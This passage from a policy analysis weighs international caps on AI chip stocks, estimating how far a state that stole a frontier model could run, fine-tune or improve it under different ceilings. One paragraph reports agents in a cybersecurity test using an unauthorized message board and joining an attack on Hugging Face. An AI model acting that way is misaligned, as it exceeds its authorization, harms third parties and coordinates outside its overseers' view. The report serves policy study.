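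Buyers already look for hardware that falls just outside the rules. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, describes buying cards that comply with US export rules as one of China's two routes to Nvidia's computing power. A treaty could count cards only once an owner gathers more than a set number in one place, whatever the manufacturer calls them.

### Chips at home, abroad and on rent

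China's other route, according to Downing, is to rent chips in foreign data centers. Suppose a company from A owns 200,000 H100-equivalents in a third state, C, and rents all of them to a laboratory in B. The chips could count toward C's total because they are on its territory, toward A's because its company owns them, or toward B's because its laboratory uses them.

Counting chips by territory is simplest, since inspectors visit buildings and C's government can cut the power. But B could then use 200,000 chips beyond its ceiling. If chips are counted by owner, A's total would include chips it cannot reach without C's help, and companies could change which state the chips count against by setting up a subsidiary. Counting by use comes closest to what the treaty is meant to limit, but inspectors would need the cloud company's customer records, and B could rent through a front company.

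The treaty could count chips by territory, except for large rentals, which would count toward the renter's state. C would deduct the 200,000 chips once B's account included them, so that nobody counted them twice. C would then want to know who was renting chips on its territory, because any it could not assign to another state would count against its own allowance.

Nvidia has introduced a private version of such a rule. Downing reports that it now requires each overseas cloud partner to keep at least 51% of its business non-Chinese. Because the quota limits only China's share of each partner's capacity, a partner that doubled the size of its data centers could also double its Chinese business. To prevent that, a cap would have to limit the number of chips.

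A model's country of origin doesn't reliably show who is using the chips it runs on. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread. That may worry American companies, but if a hospital in Singapore runs an open Chinese model on American chips, the Chinese government gains no control over the computation. The chips should count toward the state whose customer decides what they run.

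Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, states outside the treaty could still rent chips in member states, though inspectors would monitor those chips. Its notes list a ban on such rentals as a possible further step. Of Koopmanschap and Barten's eight proposals, only the MIRI draft would restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing.

Rented chips are also risky for running a stolen model. B would have to load the weights onto machines owned by someone else, who might recognize them or cut off B's access. A treaty that had to tolerate some errors could therefore be slightly less strict about rented chips than about chips on B's own soil.

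### The size of the American lead

Published estimates of how much more AI computing power the United States has than China are fairly close. IFP's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, from late 2026, puts the ratio at about 8 to 1 nationwide. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses 9 to 1. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly 7 to 1 and says that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months.

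A range of 7 to 9 is too imprecise for writing a treaty, though it is precise enough for most purposes. If the United States had a ceiling of 9 million H100-equivalents and the parties agreed to keep the present ratio, China's ceiling would be about 1.3 million at 7 to 1 and 1 million at 9 to 1. China's ceiling could therefore vary by nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whose estimate the negotiators accepted and whether they counted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

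National totals are also a poor guide to how much computing power individual laboratories have. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to the number of chips, so he estimates that the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two laboratories' models were equally capable.

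The gap in production is much wider than the gap in stocks. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites IFP's estimates of 2026 production, measured in equivalents of the B300, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. The estimates are 6.89 million for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a ratio of at least 43 to 1. China's total stock will not fall behind that quickly, because other Chinese firms also make chips and China imports and rents more. But how many chips China can expect to have without a treaty depends heavily on foreign chips, and therefore on decisions in Washington.

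### Choosing the ceilings

Like a training-run limit, a chip-stock cap could be the same for every state, but states start with such different stocks that an equal cap would require some to give up far more than others. The table starts with 8 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 1 million for China, round numbers chosen to match IFP's ratio.

| Rule | US ceiling | Chinese ceiling | Ratio |
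|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both stocks | 8 million | 1 million | 8 to 1 |
| Halve both stocks | 4 million | 500,000 | 8 to 1 |
| Equal totals, at China's present level | 1 million | 1 million | 1 to 1 |
| Equal totals, at half the US level | 4 million | 4 million | 1 to 1 |
| Partial convergence | 4 million | 2 million | 2 to 1 |

A freeze is the easiest cap to carry out, since nobody has to destroy any chips. But it gives both sides a reason to buy as many chips as possible before inspectors first count them. The parties could reduce this incentive by basing the cap on what each side held at a past date, if they could agree on those numbers.

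Proportional cuts take the same share of chips from each state, so their relative positions don't change. The cuts would have to be very deep to stop either side from training models like M. If both stocks were halved, China could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days, and the United States in less than one. At these levels, a cap mainly limits how many copies of a model each side can run and how many experiments it can try.

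An equal cap set at China's present level would require the United States to give up seven of every eight chips, most of which belong to private companies. A cap of 4 million would require it to give up half, while allowing China to quadruple its stock. The US Senate seems very unlikely to ratify either cap, even though equal totals sound fair.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes something close to a frozen ratio without a treaty. The United States would export chips as good as the best that China makes, but cap the quantity to keep a fixed advantage in computing power. China would have no say in the ratio, and the United States could not hold it fixed if Chinese factories expanded faster than expected.

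### Permanent second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) predict that China will reject any deal to pace AI development that would leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling (holding back China's AI) to get both countries to agree.

Their prediction applies especially to a chip-stock cap. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is the same for both countries on paper, even if one has eight times as many chips. A frozen ratio of chip stocks would write China's inferiority into the treaty. It would also protect the American lead from theft. Parrack describes the lead in models as "functionally illusory" if China can steal weights or methods overnight, but argues that even with equal models the United States could deploy about nine times as much AI. Chinese negotiators can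 do the same calculation, and it would give them a reason to refuse.

Chinese commentators are suspicious of the American debate about slowing down. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes experts who see both sides of that debate as attempts to contain China. *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares the proposal for a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history that was a trap. It warns that a slowdown that depends on model tests and monitoring of computing power could turn American industry standards into international rules and limit China's room to catch up. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing about the years of work behind US-Soviet nuclear coordination and hearing in reply that it "did not end well for the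 Soviet Union."

None of this is an official negotiating position, and a government that expected to bargain would want its press to sound reluctant. There are also several replies to Goldstein and Salib's prediction.

China would compare the treaty with its prospects outside it. If American production really is more than 40 times Huawei's and Washington keeps its best chips at home, the ratio could get much worse than 8 to 1, and a freeze would be an improvement for China. The same prospect would give force to an American threat to throttle China's chip supply. But Feith warns that the American advantage will last only if the United States and its allies preserve it, and complains that recent export policy has drifted. Every large sale of chips to China weakens the threat. Carrying it out would give China more reason to build its own chip industry, which would weaken later threats.

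A ceiling could also come with a right to buy chips. Belfield treats access to advanced chips as a key reason for states to join his proposed institutions, and the *If Anyone Builds It* notes also describe the freedom to make and hold chips as an incentive. If China's ceiling were 2 million chips and the treaty guaranteed it imports up to that number, China would gain hardware by signing, while the United States would give up part of its lead.

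The prediction applies only to permanent second place, so the parties could make the inequality temporary. The treaty could expire after five years, or the caps could move closer together on a fixed schedule, with each step conditional on successful inspections. China might accept being behind for a few years in return for parity later. The United States would find the last steps hardest to accept and might withdraw before reaching them.

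The United States may also be able to begin without China's agreement. Parrack argues that it can slow its own research and stay ahead because its real advantage is its chips. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) agrees that it could stay ahead, but insists on reciprocal Chinese restraint. However, a slowdown by the United States alone would not limit the stock of chips on which China could run a stolen model.

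Goldstein and Salib are probably right about permanently freezing the chip ratio at 8 to 1. Their argument is weaker against an agreement that gives China more chips than it could otherwise get, or one that narrows the gap over time.

### The cost to ordinary services

Most of what AI chips do is not dangerous. They translate documents, write software, answer customers and help doctors, and a chip-stock cap would restrict all of this along with the training of new models. The amount of AI service a country can produce is roughly:

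services = chip capacity × share used for inference × efficiency

With capacity fixed, services can grow only if the country trains less or uses its chips more efficiently. If demand triples in a year while efficiency doubles, a third of the demand goes unmet or the price rises until some customers stop buying.

The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty proposal counts this cost against a ban on making new AI chips. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but it would sacrifice everything those chips could have done outside AI research and development. The proposal favors letting production continue while inspectors monitor the chips, and leaves a ban as an option if monitoring and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Parrack's version of pacing would similarly cap the computing power that laboratories spend on research and leave deployment alone. He calculates that if China put half its chips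 into research and the United States merely matched that number, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for deployment as China.

Both approaches burden ordinary services less than a cap on all chips does, but they depend on inspectors' ability to tell one use from another. If a state runs a stolen model, that computation looks like the ordinary services these rules are meant to spare. A defender of the stock cap can say that it is both burdensome and protective because it limits every use, so no one has to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones.

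The cost depends on how high the ceiling is. A ceiling somewhat above present stocks would cost little at first, and the parties could raise it each year at an agreed rate. Within the limit, a government could auction the right to hold chips, so that they went to the highest bidders. This might not serve the public best, since an advertising company could outbid a hospital. Rising efficiency would make up for some of the lost growth, but it would also let anyone who stole model weights do more with the chips they had.

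An exemption for chips that only provide commercial services would be much riskier. Unless inspectors could verify which models those chips ran, B could steal M's weights, declare most of its data centers commercial, and run M in them.

### What a thief gains under a cap

A cap also changes how much it is worth to steal a model in the first place. In simplified form, B's calculation is:

gain from theft = value of running M + value of the training time saved − cost and risk of the theft

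The value of running M depends on how many copies B can run at once. If B's cap is 10,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1 million, it can run only a hundredth as many copies, but the value falls by less than 99% because B would use those copies for the most important work first. A small number might be enough to search an enemy's software for flaws, while an army or economy that relied on M would need many more. A cap therefore does more to discourage theft for mass use than theft for a narrow purpose such as hacking.

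A low cap makes a model less useful to B, but it also means B would need much longer to train one legally. Stealing M saves B only three days of computing if it has a million chips, but 289 days if it has 10,000, and B's chips could have done nothing else in that time. Which effect is larger depends on what B wants the model for. If it needs only a few copies for espionage, a low cap could make theft more attractive.

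The cap also makes secret methods more valuable, because a more efficient method would let B do more with the same chips, and inspectors who count chips would see no change. A state at its limit would have good reason to direct its spies toward the people who know such methods. It would also pay more for a smuggled chip than a state that was free to buy more.

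## Running a stolen model on a capped number of chips

Suppose B has stolen M and runs it unchanged. B's chips need enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to produce answers at a useful rate. An analyst can work out both requirements from M's size.

### Fitting M into memory

M's weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one copy needs at least 13 chips (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). With fewer chips, B would have to keep part of the model in ordinary server memory and fetch it repeatedly, which is too slow for most work.

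Thirteen chips leave only 40 gigabytes free for M's working memory. A model stores intermediate results for each token it has read in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again before writing the next token. The cache grows large when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor and reading what they return. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark for AI hardware, replays real coding sessions in which half of the requests contained more than about 88,000 tokens.

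If M stores 30 kilobytes per token and each agent has 100,000 tokens of text, each agent needs 3 gigabytes of memory. H100s usually come in servers of eight. Two servers have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Loading the weights leaves 280 gigabytes, enough for about 93 agents.

Spreading one copy of the weights over more chips leaves more of each chip's memory for running agents. If B spread one copy of M over 72 chips, the weights would take up 17% of the memory instead of 78%, and each chip would have room for about 22 agents instead of six. Quilici and colleagues measured the same effect on real hardware. An eight-chip server of Nvidia's B300s has 50% more memory than one of B200s, but it could hold about twice as much text in memory (43 million tokens against 22 million), because the weights took up the same space on both.

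B could also fit M on fewer chips by compressing it. If B rounded M's weights from eight bits to four, one copy would fit on seven chips, and two servers would have room for about 260 agents. Rounding can make a model's answers worse, so B would have to test how much worse M's had become.

Some real models are much larger than M. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Quilici and colleagues put in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. A model of that size needs 35 H100s at one byte per parameter, or 18 at half a byte. A state with 16 chips that stole such a model could not run it at a useful speed.

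### How many agents a ceiling allows

Once the model fits, its output depends on arithmetic:

tokens per second = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization ÷ (2 × active parameters)

M has 100 billion active parameters and needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Inference usually achieves lower utilization than training, so this example uses 10% instead of 40%. One H100 then produces 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 500 tokens per second. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read, one chip serves 10 agents.

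| B's ceiling (H100-equivalents) | Tokens per day | Agents at once | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 690 million | 160 | about 670 |
| 10,000 | 430 billion | 100,000 | about 420,000 |
| 1 million | 43 trillion | 10 million | about 42 million |

The last column counts only hours. An agent can run for all 168 hours of a week, which equals the hours of 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, make the same conversion and warn that agents can work much faster than people but the quality of their work varies. They estimate that the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so a state with a million chips could add more than two-fifths of that workforce's hours.

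The number of agents is proportional to utilization. At 1%, each chip would serve one agent, and at 40% it would serve 40. B could also run twice as many agents at half the speed without changing the total number of tokens.

### Why utilization is low

Utilization is low mainly because the chips spend much of their time reading weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so 16 of them read about 54. If B runs a single agent, the chips have to read M's 100 gigabytes of active weights for each token, which limits them to about 540 tokens per second. That uses only 0.7% of their arithmetic speed.

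B can do better by batching, where the chips read the weights once and use them to write the next token for many agents. But M uses different weights for different tokens, so with a large batch the chips have to read nearly all 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s can do this about 54 times per second. Each agent gets one token per pass, so 50 tokens per second for each agent is only just possible. With 160 agents, the chips would reach about 10% utilization, the figure in the example. But they would run out of working memory at around 93 agents, and reading the agents' stored text would also slow them.

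Three techniques can get around the limit on speed. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each pass can produce more than one token. Using four-bit instead of eight-bit weights halves the data to read. Spreading M over more chips reduces how much each one reads, which increases speed if the links between them are fast enough.

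### What benchmarks measured in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) directly tests these estimates. The company replays recorded coding sessions on a set of chips and adds agents until the responses become too slow. The sessions include pauses while tools run, and the company's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* puts the median pause at about one second.

The first tests used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per chip on its GB300 system, which links 72 chips in one rack, and 1.4 agents per chip on H200s. Nvidia says the required speed was 30 tokens per second for at least three-quarters of requests, but Artificial Analysis lists 20 tokens per second for the slowest tier.

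At 10% utilization and 30 tokens per second per agent, the formula predicts that an H200 can run about 34 agents with this model. The measured figure is 1.4, which is 24 times lower. Generating those agents' output takes about 0.4% of the chip's arithmetic speed, although the chip also has to process their long inputs. The GB300's result corresponds to about 7%, fairly close to the assumed 10%.

Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test, while Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, so the H200 result could probably be improved more. Even so, ten agents per chip looks optimistic for older hardware.

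The next table applies the measured results to the three ceilings. A GB300 chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so it counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| B's ceiling (H100-equivalents) | M, by the formula | DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s | DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 160 agents | about 22 | One rack exceeds the ceiling |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 14,000 | 230,000 |
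| 1 million | 10 million | 1.4 million | 23 million |

B could therefore exchange 10,000 H200s for 4,000 GB300s and run 16 times as many agents without changing its total under the treaty. The measure in US export rules, which takes the highest score across number formats, would count a GB300 as almost four H100s, but B could still run about 11 times as many agents for the same total.

A treaty could instead count chips by their inference performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that includes memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, uses this index and finds that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent thus became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents within a year.

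Such an index would be hard to write into a treaty, because how two chips compare depends on the model they run. Nvidia says that per megawatt of power, a GB300 system achieves up to 15 times the throughput of H200s on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but up to 80 times on the larger Kimi K3. It also says its next system, Vera Rubin, achieves up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. These are a vendor's best cases, and negotiators would have to agree on a single conversion rate for each chip.

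Software also affects how much a fixed number of chips can produce. Quilici and colleagues describe a change to SGLang, a program for running models, that made the chips alternate more evenly between processing new text and generating answers. The change raised output on DeepSeek V4 Pro by 141%, though the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Much of this software is open source, so B could download the improvements.

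### Large-scale use and small-scale misuse

The estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, but under all of them a cap limits how widely B can use M. With 10,000 chips, B could run a research workforce of 100,000 agents or put an agent in each of 100,000 military command posts, but not both at once. B could not automate the office work of a large country, which would take millions of agents.

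These ceilings are small compared with the world's supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The 10,000 ceiling is 0.05% of that, and the 1 million ceiling is 5%.

Some large-scale uses need few chips. A model can read text faster than it can write it, because the chips can process many tokens of an existing text in one pass. Assuming 40% utilization, each H100 can read about 170 million tokens a day. A government that wanted M to read 5,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 100 million people would need about 2,900 chips. A cap of 10,000 chips would allow this, even though it prevents mass automation. Drones could also carry small models on chips too weak to count under the cap.

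Much harmful use happens on a far smaller scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

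At ten agents per chip, 1,200 agents need 120 H100s, which would cost about $3.6 million. At the benchmark's rates, they would need about 860 H200s or 21 GB300s. These figures are only rough, because OpenAI's models may be larger or smaller than M and the agents may not all have run at the same time. But even the highest is less than a tenth of the 10,000 ceiling.

A ceiling of 16 chips would rule out an attack with that many agents, but it would not stop a patient attacker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, $1,000 pays for 400 chip-hours. A state with only 16 chips could supply that in 25 hours, so it could build roughly one such attack a day.

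No country would accept a cap low enough to prevent this, since its hospitals, banks and universities would need many more chips. A cap can still limit how many attacks B carries out at once. At 1,200 agents per target, B could attack about 83 targets at a time with 10,000 chips and more than 8,000 with a million.

The proposed verification methods have a similar lower limit. The scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so that inspectors can monitor frontier training and mass deployment without intruding on smaller activities. Protection against small-scale misuse has to come from other measures, such as faster software patches and ordinary policing.

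The value of a cap on scale also depends on what large numbers of agents can achieve. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains in ability. If he is right, a cap would limit B's research less than the number of agents it rules out suggests. It would still matter for work that divides easily, such as answering letters or searching thousands of computer systems for flaws.

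### Spending more computation on each problem

B can also use its chips to get better answers from M. It can let M reason at length before answering, have one group of agents check another's work, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on LessWrong, says that computation at inference can dramatically improve capabilities, but the gain varies too much between tasks for one figure to summarize it.

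A simple model of repeated attempts helps to explain why. Suppose M solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, and B can recognize a correct answer. After k attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and more than 99% in 500.

The number of chips determines how many attempts B can make. If an attempt takes a million tokens, B can make about 690 attempts a day with 16 chips, 430,000 with 10,000 chips, and 43 million with a million chips. If M succeeds at a task once in 100,000 attempts, B has a 0.7% chance of success within a day with 16 chips and a 99% chance with 10,000. With 16 chips, B would take about 145 days to make 100,000 attempts. If M succeeds only once in 10 million attempts, B has a 4% chance of success within a day with 10,000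 chips and a 99% chance with a million.

A cap on chips therefore limits how many agents B can run and how difficult a problem they can solve in a given time, while a limit on training runs restricts neither. Extra inference can also partly replace training. On some tasks, a smaller model given many attempts may match a larger one given only a few.

The calculation works best when answers are easy to check. B can test an attack on software by running it, and a computer can check a formal mathematical proof. No quick test shows which of 10,000 military strategies is best, so B would need M or a human expert to judge them, and more attempts would help less. Real attempts are also not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If M lacks an idea that the solution requires, p may be close to zero, and no realistic number of chips will help.

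Some reasoning steps also have to happen one after another. At 50 tokens per second, a chain of 10 million tokens takes a little over two days, whether B has 16 chips or a million. Once the model has enough chips to run fast, more chips let B follow more chains at once but do little to speed up each one. A cap therefore restricts a broad search more than a single long chain of reasoning.

### Falling inference costs

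Epoch AI estimates that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices at a given level of performance are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the fall in the price of reaching a given test score as a proxy for gains in inference efficiency. To estimate how quickly that price falls, it matches models' current prices, and older ones saved by the Internet Archive, to their scores on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering.

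Prices are an imperfect proxy because they also fall when companies accept lower profits, buy better chips, or train smaller models that match older, larger ones. If B keeps running the stolen model M on the same chips, it gains only from better software and compression. To gain more, B would have to replace its chips or switch to a more efficient model, which it could train, download or steal.

If B can make those changes, a fixed ceiling constrains B less each year. With a ninefold annual improvement, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 next year and about 120 the year after. To keep B's use of M-level AI constant, the treaty would have to lower the ceiling at the same rate. At the upper estimate of 900-fold, the same work would need only about 11 chips after one year, and no schedule of cuts could match that rate.

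But B would benefit from efficiency gains with or without a cap. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If B's stock grew at that rate without a cap, B would have about 11 times as many H100-equivalents after two years. If efficiency rose ninefold a year, B could then do 81 times as much M-level work as at the start under the cap, and nearly 900 times as much without it.

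## Improving a stolen model on a capped number of chips

B will probably not leave M as A trained it. It may want to remove the safeguards, teach the model subjects that A left out, and later train something better. Rearranging the earlier formula for FLOP performed gives the time each job takes:

time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s can complete 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the most the MIRI draft would allow in one run, in about seven hours. Training a new model of M's size on the same chips would take 289 days.

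| Job | 16 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning (10^20 FLOP) | about 4 hours | 25 seconds | under a second |
| Heavy post-training (10^23 FLOP) | about 180 days | about 7 hours | about 4 minutes |
| New model of M's size (10^26 FLOP) | about 500 years | about 290 days | about 3 days |
| Successor ten times larger (10^27 FLOP) | about 5,000 years | about 8 years | about 29 days |

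The light job uses about 170 million tokens of training text, which is more than B would need to remove M's safeguards. The shortest times are theoretical, because training steps must run in order and B could not usefully spread a small job over so many chips. Reinforcement learning would take longer than the times in the table, because generating attempts is inference, which runs at 10% utilization. If B used all 10^23 FLOP to generate attempts, 10,000 chips would need about 28 hours.

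With 16 chips, B would also run out of memory. Standard training stores each weight along with a correction and some running averages, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For M, that is 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s. B could avoid this by freezing M's weights and training a small set of additional ones, which is enough for light fine-tuning but changes the model less.

A ceiling of 10,000 chips therefore greatly slows the training of a successor to M but hardly affects fine-tuning, including the removal of safeguards. The treaty would have to hold B below about 100 chips to make the heavy post-training job take even a month.

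### What the theft saves

With 10,000 chips, B saves the 289 days of training M and can spend them running 100,000 of M's agents.

B also avoids the experiments that A ran before the final training run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. If A's ratio was the same, B saves roughly another 96 days. But the weights don't include the results of those experiments, so B would have to run many of them itself before training a successor.

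The cap slows B's progress toward a better model, but B keeps M. If M is already dangerous, slowing that progress helps little. The cap also gives B a reason to steal again. With 10,000 chips, B would need eight years to train a model ten times larger than M, so it would do much better to wait for A to train one and steal that.

B can meanwhile distill M into a smaller model that takes less computation to run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the teacher's training computation. If B could do as well with M, distilling it would take 10,000 chips about nine days. DistilBERT is an old and very small model, so B might lose more of M's ability. A distilled copy is also usually no more capable than the original, so B would need other methods to get a better model.

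### How better methods wear the cap away

If better methods cut the training computation for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a fixed stock of chips can do the work of a larger one:

equivalent chips = actual chips × g^years

A widely used estimate puts g at about six. B's 10,000 chips would then be as effective after one year as 60,000 are today, and after two years as effective as 360,000. The time to train a model as good as M would fall from 289 days to 48 after one year and to eight after two.

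The estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. To do this they assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. They then related ability C to training computation F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much ability a developer gains from more computation, and b is the quality of its methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe isolates k, which averaged 0.168 across the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

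The value of k is estimated from twelve models, four in each family, and the estimated annual gain is very sensitive to it. Using only the LLaMA 2 models gives a fourfold annual gain, while using only the LLaMA 3.1 models gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

Other estimates are both higher and lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of about three- or fourfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

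A state under a tight cap would mostly be following others, and followers may improve faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach a given score. It finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025 and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year. One reader objected that most of the effect comes from two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had made up for poor methods with huge amounts of computation, so almost any later model looked efficient beside them. That is a good reason to discount the 60-fold figure, but it matters less for B, because M may be wasteful too.

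| Annual gain | 10,000 chips after one year | After two years | Time to match M after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (lower estimates) | 30,000 | 90,000 | about 32 days |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 60,000 | 360,000 | about 8 days |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 100,000 | 1 million | about 3 days |
| 20-fold (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*) | 200,000 | 4 million | about 17 hours |

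Even at the lowest of these rates, two years turn a job of more than nine months into one of about a month.

### Reinforcement learning and the size of the run

These estimates mostly describe pre-training. B already has a pre-trained model, so it cares more about how quickly reinforcement learning is improving, but the data on that are much worse. Developers rarely publish how much computation they spend on post-training, and the pretraining loss curves that Kaplan and OpenAI's Pachocki have shared don't include it.

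The limited evidence suggests large gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores on its capabilities index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an estimate that the gains from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests were equivalent to using about ten times as much training computation, though these models also use more inference. That was one jump, and nobody has enough data to estimate an annual rate from it. Negotiators would be unwise to assume that post-training improves more slowly than pre-training.

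A low cap could also last longer than the table suggests, because some better methods may save a smaller share of computation in small runs than in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Most of the smaller improvements they tested saved about the same share at every size, but together they reduced the computation needed by less than tenfold.

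Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the size of training runs in 2023 and attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more in larger runs. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from new methods than those with small budgets.

If so, a cap low enough to keep B's runs small would also keep B from using some of the best methods. This would strengthen a ceiling of 16 chips more than one of 10,000, since with 10,000 chips B could still complete a run as large as M's in under a year and so use any method that works at that size. The evidence is thin, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year before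 February 2026 without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs.

### Stolen research secrets

Suppose B's spies steal unpublished methods from A that are a year ahead of anything B knows. At the sixfold rate, B's 10,000 chips can immediately do the work of 60,000, and B can train a model as good as M in 48 days. Each theft gives B a one-time gain and doesn't speed up its later progress. To stay level with A, B needs either researchers as good as A's or a spy who keeps reporting.

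Developers guard such knowledge closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact the published report. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

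How easily methods leak depends on what they consist of. Some are ideas that an engineer can remember and describe to a new employer. But in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues, mainly from experience, that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Epoch AI finds this plausible. If training methods had improved tenfold a year, they would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' designs differ too little to explain that. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text, and the leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data.

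Training data would be harder to steal than an idea. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, 40 times as much as M's weights, and would need almost four days to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, giving the defenders more time to notice. However, B could use M to write much of its training text. At the rate in the previous section, 10,000 chips running M could produce ten trillion tokens in 23 days. B would still have to work out what to ask for and which answers to keep, but stealing the weights would give it part of A's advantage in data.

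### Whether scarce chips slow research

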